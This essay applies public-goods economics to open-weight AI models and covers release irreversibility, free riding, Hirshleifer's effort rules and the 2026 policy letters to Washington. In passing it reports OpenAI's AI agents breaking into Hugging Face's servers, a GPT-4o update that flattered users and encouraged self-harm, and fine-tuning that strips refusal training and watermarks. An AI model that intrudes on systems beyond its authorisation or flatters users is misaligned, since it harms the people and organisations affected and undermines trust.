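# Open-weight AI as a collective good: shared benefits, shared risks and who should manage them

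## What open-weight models and public goods are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, are available for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and share it without asking the company that made it. One company's decision to publish therefore brings benefits and harms to many people who had no say in it. Economists developed terms for such situations long before AI, using examples such as street lighting and factory smoke, and people debating open-weight models now rely heavily on these terms.

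### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. In training, a computer takes a passage of text, has the model guess the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), compares the guess with what actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the guess would have been better. The weights are the numbers left after a vast number of these adjustments. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying its weights costs almost nothing. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives a range of sizes from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, as these numbers are also called. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 trillion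 parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, though running it at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips.

A customer of a hosted service never receives this file. The customer sends a request, and the company runs the model on its machines and returns an answer. The company may filter both the request and the answer. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, likened a model to a helper. He said some companies control every exchange with the helper, while others offer one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

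People can run the model on their own computers with no connection to its developer, so patient records or trade secrets never leave the building. Researchers can record what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. Anyone can switch off the filters, which are separate programs. Anyone with the skill and some computing power can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests. A fine-tuned copy of either kind is a derivative of the original.

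Some owners of closed models also sell fine-tuning; Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 among the models that customers could adapt this way. But the training runs on the owner's machines, and the owner can look at the data and refuse the job. The difference between open and closed models mattered after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack. According to CBS News, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed Claude models wrongly flagged this work as attempted hacking and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

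### Open-weight and open-source

Many people, including most of the companies that publish these models, call them "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that, for AI models, the phrase mainly means open weights. Open source and open weights are different. Traditional software is mostly source code, so publishing the code publishes nearly everything. A model has more parts, and a developer can publish or withhold each one. The OECD's *AI openness* groups them into code (for training, testing and running the model), documentation, and data, which includes both the training data and the weights.

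In the strict sense, an open-source model has public weights, code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Specialists still disagree about exactly which parts a developer must release. An open-weight model only has to have public weights. Meta's Llama models are not open source in the strict sense, because their licence restricts what users may do and Meta released the code for running them but not the code for training them. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, came with its data and code but also with limits on use.

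Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open-source AI is the best known. Mozilla does point to a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. CBS News applies an easier test, requiring only that the source code be public, and counts Moonshot AI's Kimi as both open-weight and open-source.

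The missing training data matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what went into a model or rebuild it from scratch, but much less to someone who wants to change it. An ordinary program is hard to alter without its source code, whereas developers can fine-tune a model from its weights without any of the original training data. Most of the practical consequences of openness, good and bad, therefore follow from releasing the weights alone.

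### Who publishes them

Chinese companies hold most of the top places among popular open models in late 2026. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures, names Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek. It reports more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Zhipu, MiniMax and Xiaomi also publish large models. The French company Mistral has released the weights of its Large 4 model, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

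American companies have recently been returning to open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. An Amazon vice president said in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) that no American firm of Amazon's reputation was offering an open-weight model. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes models that the two companies have released for businesses to run on their own servers. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer some open-weight models alongside their closed ones.

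National labels can be misleading because developers build on one another's work. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or chip-specific versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a report on Hugging Face's summer figures. Use of open-weight models has also grown quickly. Gillin cites the web company Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many models. The open-weight share of that traffic, measured in text processed, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, though one company's traffic may not match the market as a whole.

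### What the developer gives up at release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies already on their machines.

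Release is irreversible because anyone who kept a copy of the weights can upload it elsewhere, even after a hosting platform takes the model down. Bengio and colleagues think that takedowns still deter many casual wrongdoers. The developer also cannot force an update, so a product built on the old weights keeps their flaws until its maker replaces them.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what people do with it after downloading it from a platform, only how often they download it. Casper and colleagues note that even researchers trying to trace the spread and use of these models find it hard. By contrast, Anthropic could discover that some accounts were using Claude in ways that might support the development of biological weapons, and could ban and report them, because every request passed through its own system.

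A developer that cannot see how its model is used also cannot exclude users. The owner of a hosted model can check who its customers are and close an account. A published model may carry a licence that forbids certain uses, but the developer can sue over a breach only after learning of it and finding the person responsible.

Some of this control passes to whoever runs a copy for others. Amazon offers Ergo on Bedrock, its hosting service, where it can set terms and cut off customers, though a customer it cut off could still download the model. The owner of a closed model keeps its control only as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but judged that security at some companies may not hold against sophisticated attackers.

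### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if it is practical to keep people who don't pay from using it.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich | Common good: fish in a lake open to all |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a television subscription | Public good: street lighting |

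*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) fills the same table with global examples: an oil reserve that crosses borders is a private good, ocean fish stocks are a common good, satellite networks are a club good, and a stable climate is a public good.

Rivalry and excludability come in degrees and can change. A road becomes rival when it is congested. Over-the-air television was a public good for anyone with an aerial until broadcasters learned to scramble the signal and sell decoders. A hosted AI model is closest to a club good, since its owner decides who can use it. Publishing the weights permanently removes the owner's power to exclude people. The weights are also non-rival, since one person's download leaves no less for anyone else. Whether they are a true public good is still open to dispute, because the largest models need such expensive equipment.

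### Externalities and free riding

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the usual harmful example, and vaccination is the usual beneficial one, because it also protects the neighbours. People who weigh only their own gains and losses will produce too many harmful externalities and too few beneficial ones. Releasing a model has both kinds. A clinic that adapts the model to write up its notes benefits, and a person cheated by a fraudster using another copy is harmed, though neither took part in the decision to release it.

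Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. It is the typical problem with public goods, because nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety. A company that invests in safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Each company or country can hope to rely on the others' efforts, and when many do so, the total effort falls short of what would be best for all of them.

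How much would be best? The standard answer comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, in a paper of 1954 that Blomquist and colleagues list among the key works on the subject. For a private good the rule is simple. Each unit goes to one person, so it is worth producing if that person values it at more than it costs. A unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so everyone's valuations have to go into the sum. Society should provide the good up to the point where the marginal benefits of all the people concerned (what one further unit is worth to each of them) add up to the marginal cost (what that further unit costs to produce). For *n* people and a quantity *Q*:

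MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Suppose ten AI developers could all use a tool that tests models for dangerous behaviour. The tool would cost $6 million to build and be worth $2 million to each developer, and once it existed, nobody could keep the others from using it. The total benefit would be $20 million, so building it would leave the group $14 million better off. But a developer who built it alone would lose $4 million, so none of them will build it alone. An improved version would cost another $6 million and add only $0.5 million to each developer's benefit, or $5 million in total. Counting only the benefits to these developers, the improvement would not be worth its cost.

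The obvious remedy is for all ten developers to split the cost. Each would pay 0.6 and come out 1.4 ahead. But a developer who expects the other nine to pay anyway does better by contributing nothing and keeping the full 2, and if all ten reason this way, the tool doesn't get built. Even four developers could build it at a profit, each paying 1.5 and coming out 0.5 ahead, but the other six would each gain 2 without paying, so every developer would prefer to be among those six.

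A group this small could still get the tool built. The ten developers could sign a pledge to pay only if all of them sign. Refusing would then save a developer 0.6 but lose it a tool worth 2. This works if everyone knows what the tool is worth to everyone else. But if each developer's share depends on what it says it would gain, it has reason to understate that gain, as Samuelson pointed out. Alternatively, the tool might be worth 7 to one very large developer, which would then build it alone and let the others free-ride. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, suggest that a few powerful states could be in roughly this position on AI safety. A builder that could restrict access to the tool could also sell that access, making the tool a club good. This would shut out anyone unable to pay, even though letting them in would cost nothing.

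The sum of 20 also counts only the value to developers. A tool that makes models safer also protects people who might otherwise suffer a fraud or a cyberattack, and those people have no part in any bargain among the ten developers. If the improved version were worth 2 to them, its total value would be 7 against a cost of 6, so by Samuelson's condition it should be built. The ten developers would not build it even if they agreed perfectly with one another, because it would be worth only 5 to them.

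## Why open models and their safety are both called collective goods

Some writers on AI policy call open models public goods, and others use the same term for AI safety. Both groups reason in much the same way, but their conclusions can conflict. If models are public goods, someone should pay for more releases, but if safety is one, someone should pay for more precautions, which could include keeping certain weights private.

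### The argument step by step

The whole argument has six steps:

1. Released weights are non-rival, and nobody can practicably keep others from using them.
2. Their benefits therefore reach people who paid nothing for them.
3. Their harms reach people who had no part in the decision to release them.
4. Measures that reduce these harms protect everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them.
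5. Companies and governments that weigh only their own costs and benefits will therefore do too little.
6. Making up the difference takes some joint arrangement, such as a shared fund or a law.

People who never download an open model can still benefit from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (Zhipu), gives several examples. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about its model. Security teams can run the model on their own machines to look for weaknesses in software. Smaller companies can build on it without paying for the original training and compete with larger ones, so even customers of closed models may pay less.

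The harms can spread just as widely. Tse and colleagues describe how users of open models can avoid content labels. A company that hosts a model can add a hidden watermark to whatever the model generates, which helps platforms and fact-checkers recognise AI-generated content. Someone running the weights at home can leave the watermark out, or remove any labelling built into the weights by fine-tuning them. An unlabelled forged video can then mislead people who have never used AI.

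A developer deciding whether to release feels only part of these effects. In his model of the decision, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, has a private developer maximise

profit − χ × harm

where χ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of the harm that the developer bears, for instance through lawsuits. Society as a whole would subtract all of the harm from all of the benefits, and would make a further deduction because nobody can recall the copies.

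Suppose χ is one tenth, and ignore the deduction for copies. One release would earn its developer 5, bring a total benefit of 15 to everyone, including the developer, and cause harm of 20. The developer counts only 2 of that harm, so it expects a net gain of 5 − 2 = 3 and publishes, although society loses 5. Another release would cost its developer 1 in lost subscriptions, bring a total benefit of 40, and also cause harm of 20. The developer expects a net result of −1 − 2 = −3 and keeps the weights private, although society would have gained 20. Developers who ignore effects on others can therefore publish too much or too little.

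Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the collective good, a low risk of AI catastrophe, from the tools that provide it. If the risk is low, it is low for everybody, and no country can keep that benefit to itself. But the tools include computing power and specialised staff, which are rival, and methods that a company can patent or keep secret. Some safety measures hardly protect outsiders. A filter that stops a company's chatbot from giving bad medical advice mainly helps the company's customers, who can pay for it or go elsewhere.

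Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular open model of 2025 from each of ten organisations whose models people download most. None of it mentioned training meant to make safeguards harder to remove, and only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. These findings fit the argument that developers do too little about safety, but Casper and colleagues note that developers may have done such work without reporting it, or that good methods may not have existed yet.

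*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives a reason to expect developers to spend too little on safety. Some training data makes models safer, but a developer that takes the time to collect it may fall behind rivals that don't. If the developer then publishes the data, those rivals can use it too.

The final step, from a shortfall to a joint arrangement, is the least secure. A shortfall doesn't prove that any arrangement would work, or that the harm it prevented would outweigh the burdens it imposed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) maps the research literature on AI safety and AI ethics. In that literature, researchers who treat safety as a collective-action problem largely agree that competition undermines precautions, but disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable. The argument also doesn't favour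 one kind of arrangement. A summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the people involved as options.

### Which steps are economics

Economics contributes the definitions and one inference. If protection reaches people who don't pay for it, and everyone weighs only their own gains and costs, the group will provide less protection than Samuelson's condition requires. The inference also holds for lighthouses and vaccines.

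The other steps are claims about AI, and some are much better supported than others. Hardly anyone disputes that a developer cannot recall published weights, but people disagree about how much harm a release causes, how much a given precaution reduces it, and how far that reduction extends beyond the developer's customers. The answers may differ between models. Someone could accept all the economics and still think that the harms from today's models are too small to justify a joint arrangement.

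### Three ways that efforts combine

In the earlier example of ten developers and a testing tool, it didn't matter who paid, because every dollar counted equally. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work like this. He compared three rules for turning separate efforts into the amount that the whole group enjoys:

- **Total effort:** the group gets the sum of all the efforts.
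- **Best single effort:** the group gets only the largest.
- **Weakest effort:** the group gets only the smallest.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city under attack to illustrate three rules for how individual efforts combine. If the builders all strengthen one wall, their efforts add up. If each builds a separate wall around the city, only the highest wall matters. If each builds one stretch of a single wall, the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch.

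Suppose three actors make efforts of 8, 5 and 2:

| Rule | Result | If the 8 becomes 9 | If the 2 becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Best single effort | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Weakest effort | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When the outcome depends on everyone's total effort, it doesn't matter who does more. When it depends on the largest single effort, helping the least active actor makes no difference unless that actor overtakes the leader. When it depends on the smallest effort, extra work by the leader makes no difference, and 6 of the leader's 8 units were already wasted because the least active actor contributed only 2.

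Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be worst under best single effort and mildest under weakest effort. When only the largest effort counts, everyone but the leader can stop working without losing any of the benefit, so each may wait for someone else to lead. An actor can't free-ride when the smallest effort counts, because doing less than the others lowers the result for itself too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the rules on players who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed this ordering.

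The mild result for weakest-effort goods depends on the actors being alike, as Varian's model of system failures shows. Suppose two companies' products rely on each other, and an effort of *x* costs *x* and leaves a chance of failure of e⁻ˣ, so that each extra bit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. A company will stop adding effort once the chance of failure multiplied by its loss from a failure falls to 1. A company that would lose 10 stops at a 10% chance of failure, while one that would lose 2 stops at 50%.

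The table gives the resulting chance of failure:

| | Each company would lose 10 | One would lose 10, the other 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, each acting for itself | 10% | 10% |
| Total effort, best for both together | 5% | 8% |
| Weakest effort, each acting for itself | 10% | 50% |
| Weakest effort, best for both together | 10% | 17% |

When safety depends on the weakest effort, there is no shortfall if the companies are alike. If they differ, the company with less to lose sets the level of effort for both, and the chance of failure is three times what would be best for them. These figures are optimistic, because a company that expects its partner to do nothing has no reason to do anything either. Varian also finds that when actors' costs differ, adding more actors makes a weakest-effort system less reliable.

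AI developers differ widely in what they would lose from a disaster, and the users of their models differ even more. The victims of an attack may have no say. If outsiders would lose another 20 in the unequal case, the optimal chance of failure under weakest effort falls from 17% to about 6%, but the two companies still settle at a 50% chance.

### Research, patches and releases

"AI safety" covers activities that fall under all three rules, so no single remedy suits all of it.

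Much safety research depends on the best single effort. A method for making safeguards hard to remove needs to be invented only once, and any developer can use it after publication. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) the same way. Paying a few very capable teams and publishing their findings therefore makes more sense than requiring every small company that fine-tunes a model to do its own research. This description is only approximate, because nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed, so several attempts are better than one.

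Routine testing is closer to total effort, because thousands of derivatives need checking for flaws and each tester who checks a different one adds to what everybody knows. Blomquist and colleagues also place common safety-assessment standards in this category. They compare them with the international phase-out of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, which needed both the countries that produced the gases and those that used them. They warn that without common standards, developers might move their work to places with lighter rules. The natural remedy for total-effort problems is to share the cost widely.

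Patches for a flawed model are harder to classify because, as Tse and colleagues point out, they help only where downstream developers choose to adopt them. When a flaw hurts only the people using a particular product, each maker that patches its product protects some more people, and the efforts add up. But suppose a patient's records pass through four hospital programs built on the same weights, and an attacker can reach the records through any one of them. If one maker hasn't installed the patch, the weakest effort determines how safe the records are, and the other three makers' patches do little to protect them. A patch doesn't stop someone who wants to misuse the old weights under any of the rules, because that person will keep them.

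Varian's analysis suggests different legal remedies for these cases. Where efforts add up, a court can make the party that could prevent a failure most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. Because that party then bears the full cost of a failure, it has reason to take the right amount of care. Under weakest effort, this generally doesn't work because every party has to act, and a party that expects full compensation has little reason to. Varian shows that a negligence rule can solve this problem. The court sets a level of care, and only parties that fall below it pay for the others' losses. For patches, that might mean a deadline for installing important updates, with practical help for small companies that would otherwise miss it.

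Decisions about release follow the weakest-effort rule more strictly. Suppose three developers have models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and read the efforts of 8, 5 and 2 as their levels of caution. If the least cautious developer publishes its weights, the other two can no longer keep that capability from the public, however careful they are. The outcome depends on the developer with the least to lose or the most to gain, and the chance that one will publish rises with the number of developers. Giving the most careful developer more money doesn't change this. The remedy has to be a minimum standard for every developer with such a model, and a way to check that they all meet it.

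A standard for releases would at least apply to fewer parties than a standard for patches, because only a small number of companies can train the most capable models, while a popular model may have many thousands of derivatives. But a mistaken release is harder to correct than a late patch, because a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that openness provides much of the safety. When anyone can examine a model, researchers around the world can look for ways it might fail, build filters and monitoring tools, and repeat one another's safety tests. No company's safety staff could match their number or variety. Security tools then become a public good that improves as more people contribute.

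This account is plausible for research and testing, where the result depends on the best single effort or on everyone's combined effort, but much less convincing for patches and releases. A researcher who finds a flaw in an open model cannot make anyone install the fix. If security tools are a public good, they are also open to free riding, and open weights make the research possible but do not fund it. Casper and colleagues support more openness about research and testing, but describe private incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models as "currently limited".

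### Does the cost of computing spoil the argument?

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) question whether open models are public goods. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, they argue that weights on their own are "inert", because using a large model requires expensive chips and electricity, and usually further training and an interface. They therefore class the leading models as impure public goods, or even as club goods.

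They compare such a model to a library of openly licensed books that anyone may borrow. The collection has grown so large that ordinary visitors can't find anything without hiring a private guide. The books are still public goods, but the knowledge in them goes mostly to people who can afford a guide. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who use open models, raises a similar difficulty. It cites earlier work finding that open-source projects succeed when their products are cheap to distribute and run. Weights are cheap to distribute, but the largest models are not cheap to run.

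The objection is partly right, since a school with no budget gains little from being allowed to download a 1-trillion-parameter model it can't afford to run. Smaller models need much less equipment, and hosting companies compete to run large ones for a fee, but neither option gives the school free use of the largest model. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for the computing as well as the training.

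The objection weakens the claim about safety much less. The cost of equipment prevents some wrongdoers, as well as some schools, from running open models, and Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest ones will come mainly from people with substantial resources. But anyone could be a victim of that misuse. If ten criminal groups can afford to run a dangerous model, a measure that stops them protects millions of people who could never have run it themselves. Protection from a model's misuse is therefore close to a pure public good, even if the model itself is an impure one.

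Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, treat the whole question as one of degree. They call language models "quasi-public goods" and score five of them from 0 to 1 on non-rivalry, non-excludability and net effects on society. The average of the three is the model's Public Goods Index:

| Model | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net effects | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
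| Qwen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Claude | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The two open-weight families rank first, as expected, but the non-rivalry scores are strange. Zhang and Zhang base them largely on companies' usage limits for their hosted services and on how many people use the models. These factors measure how crowded a service is, not whether one person's download leaves less for others, which it never does for published weights. If Qwen received 1.00 for non-rivalry, as Llama does, its index would rise to 0.87 and it would rank first. Zhang and Zhang also attribute Llama's lead to an exceptionally high score for effects on society, but their table gives Qwen a higher one.

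Their general point holds despite these problems. Many goods lie between a private good, such as a sandwich, and a public good, such as street lighting, and a company chooses where to place its next model. They calculate that OpenAI's index fell from 0.86 for GPT-2, whose weights it published, to 0.37 for GPT-4, which it kept closed. The collective-good argument therefore also varies in strength. The harder it is to exclude people from a model or from the protection against it, the more free riding one should expect.

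### Companies that gain from openness and from safety

By this argument, companies will provide too little of whatever they can't charge for. Yet some spend large sums on models and then give the weights away. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models and also charges for running Qwen on its cloud service. Releasing weights may also attract programmers who improve the company's tools, or weaken a rival that sells access to a closed model. In Zhang and Zhang's theory, a company keeps restricting access until the extra income no longer outweighs the loss of future users, technical progress and reputation. Some companies reach that point while their models are still almost fully open.

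So the market can supply open models without charity, at least for a while. But such a company will publish models only as long as doing so is profitable. Tan and colleagues note that Meta could stop releasing models at any time, or add restrictions to future licences. The profit from a release also gives its developer no reason to prevent harm to strangers. In Commey's formula, a higher profit makes the developer more willing to publish at any given level of harm. The market can therefore supply plenty of free models while still providing far too little safety.

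Safety can also be profitable. Business customers avoid models that leak their data, and a scandal can drive away users. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* claims that careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage, but acknowledges that this depends on how consumers respond to safety. If enough consumers paid extra for safer products, careful developers could have the advantage.

That works best when the buyer is also the person at risk. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes about its patients, but it has much less reason to pay for training that stops criminals from using other copies of the same weights. A developer may also escape blame for what those criminals do. Tse and colleagues observe that developers of open-weight models often can't trace a particular misuse to its source, and outsiders will have trouble too.

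AI developers also partly share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant is the standard example of losing public trust. One AI disaster could turn the public against every developer, including the careful ones. Each developer would therefore benefit from the others' precautions, and could hope to rely on those instead of taking its own. The paper suggests that a legal requirement to carry insurance might even raise the industry's profits by preventing such a disaster.

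### The Oxford-led paper and its two warnings

Blomquist and colleagues, a group led from Oxford with members in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, published a paper in March 2025 on whether treating AI safety as a global public good would help governments manage it. They argue that this approach gives governments a reason to cooperate that also fits their own interests, justifies public spending where companies spend too little, and points to existing institutions that governments could learn from, such as those in public health and climate policy. But they do not recommend particular policies, and two of their warnings apply directly to open-weight models.

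Calling AI safety a collective good may weaken accountability. A few leading developers and states build advanced AI, so at present it is reasonable to hold them responsible for its safety. If safety becomes everybody's task, they may find it easier to do less. Blomquist and colleagues point to nuclear, aviation and food safety, where national or regional rules usually came before international ones. They suggest a similar path for AI, partly because it keeps clear who is responsible at each level.

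The danger is real, but it comes from a loose reading of the economics. A good that benefits everyone does not need equal contributions from everyone. If research depends on the best single effort, the developers with the best researchers should do most of it. If secrecy about a dangerous capability depends on the weakest effort, only those who have the capability have a duty to keep it secret, and a country with no advanced developers has nothing to withhold. Hirshleifer's rules can therefore make responsibility more specific if people say which part of safety they mean.

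Poorer countries worry that safety rules written elsewhere will slow their use of AI. This worry applies especially to open-weight models, because a rule against releasing the strongest ones would most hurt people who can't afford the closed alternatives. In climate negotiations, similar worries led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but rich ones have more.

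The other warning is that safety work can make AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". A method for understanding what happens inside a model helps people find dangerous behaviour, but may also help them build a more powerful model. Making a model more reliable helps a doctor who uses it, but may help a fraudster just as much. A government that shares such work with a rival could strengthen that rival, so it may decide to keep the research secret, even though the research ought to be a public good.

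According to the paper, some safety work can mostly be separated from advances in capability, including plans for responding to accidents, tools that detect harmful content, and shutdown mechanisms. Governments and companies could publish this work freely. Research on making advanced systems follow human intentions, and tests that need sophisticated reasoning by an AI, are much harder to separate. For these, the paper suggests trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure, which would make part of the research a club good. Companies may also present ordinary product improvements as safety work, a practice called "safety-washing", so a public fund for safety research would need some way to tell the difference.

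Even where sharing safety research is harmless, companies may invest less in it if they expect to pay the full cost of every advance and then give it away. Calling the research a public good could then reduce how much of it gets done, unless public funding or an agreement to split the cost comes with it.

### "Public good" and "good for the public"

In everyday speech, a public good is anything that benefits the public. The economist's definition doesn't depend on whether the thing is beneficial. A hospital bed benefits the public, but it is rival, meaning one patient's use prevents another's, so economists don't call it a public good. Instructions for making nerve gas, once posted online, are non-rival, and nobody can be sure of keeping others from getting them. Economists call a harmful thing of this kind a public bad.

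Political statements about AI often mix the two meanings. Blomquist and colleagues compare several from 2024. Scientists from China and the West who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the same month, aimed to promote AI itself as a global public good and stressed its contribution to goals such as better health and education. A United Nations advisory body applied the term to shared scientific knowledge. People could support all three statements and still disagree about whether a particular company should publish its weights.

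Zhang and Zhang's index also combines the meanings, since a third of each score measures whether a model's effects on society are good. Their computer simulation gives a reason to separate them. Subsidies for open-source models raised the average index sharply but improved social welfare much less than a package of several policies did. The exact sizes of these effects mean little because they depend on assumptions that Zhang and Zhang chose, but the simulation illustrates how a market can become more "public" with little improvement in social welfare.

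Tan and colleagues warn other researchers not to conflate open source with public good, because free weights may do little for people who can't run them. The opposite concern is that some people will use them to cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, though this depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Once released, a modest translation model and a model that could guide a biological attack would be equally non-rival and equally hard to withdraw. Economists would therefore call both equally public, but the case for releasing each would be very different.

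## The case for free release and public funding

Supporters of free release think the main problem with open-weight models is that companies publish too few of them. In the earlier example, a developer kept its weights private to avoid a small loss, although publishing them would have left society much better off. Supporters think this case is typical. Many of them mainly want governments not to interfere. Others expect companies to stop publishing sooner or later, and want public money or new legal incentives to keep open models coming.

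### Two letters to Washington

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival the best from OpenAI and Anthropic (NDTV Profit, *Kimi Effect?*). News then emerged that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

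Startups objected first. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on behalf of more than 200 startups, by the count in The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The startups argued that losing access to foreign models would weaken them and give the AI giants a monopoly. Many American startups build their products on Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt, so a ban would have immediately raised their costs.

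Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published a broader open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir; the model developers Mistral and Reflection; the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator; and nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026) noted the same day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, had not signed.

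Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 names as of 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive rejects a ban but wants mandatory safety testing.

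The two groups wanted slightly different things. The startups wanted to keep using foreign models. The companies behind the second letter wrote about keeping America competitive and, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune, never mentioned China or Moonshot. A ban on Chinese models alone would hurt a startup that uses them, but it could help an American company that publishes a rival open model.

### Access, competition and security

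The signatories of the Nvidia letter begin by comparing open-weight AI to open-source software. In the 1980s some programmers began publishing their source code, despite the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. Most of the internet and many American military systems now run on open-source programs. The signatories expect open weights to spread AI in the same way. A university or small manufacturer can adapt an open model instead of paying to train its own, and use an expensive closed model only when the job needs it.

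They also expect more competition. Many companies can run the same open model for customers, so each has to offer a better price or a faster service, and the makers of chips and applications compete for their business in turn. A customer unhappy with one host can take its fine-tuned model to another, whereas the customer of a closed model depends on the owner, who may raise the price or withdraw the model. Hindustan Times applies this point to countries, arguing that if a nation's hospitals and offices all rely on one foreign supplier, the supplier's government could cut them off overnight.

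On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can study and run themselves. How much open models help defenders in practice is disputed. The signatories add that closed models aren't automatically safe, because thieves may steal them, customers may misuse them, and outsiders may never hear about their faults. If much of the economy relies on two or three closed models, a fault in one can do damage in many places at once.

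The letter asks the government for computing power for startups and researchers, for shared datasets and testing tools, and for no "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks lawmakers to protect distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, and to deal separately with unlawful copying from closed models.

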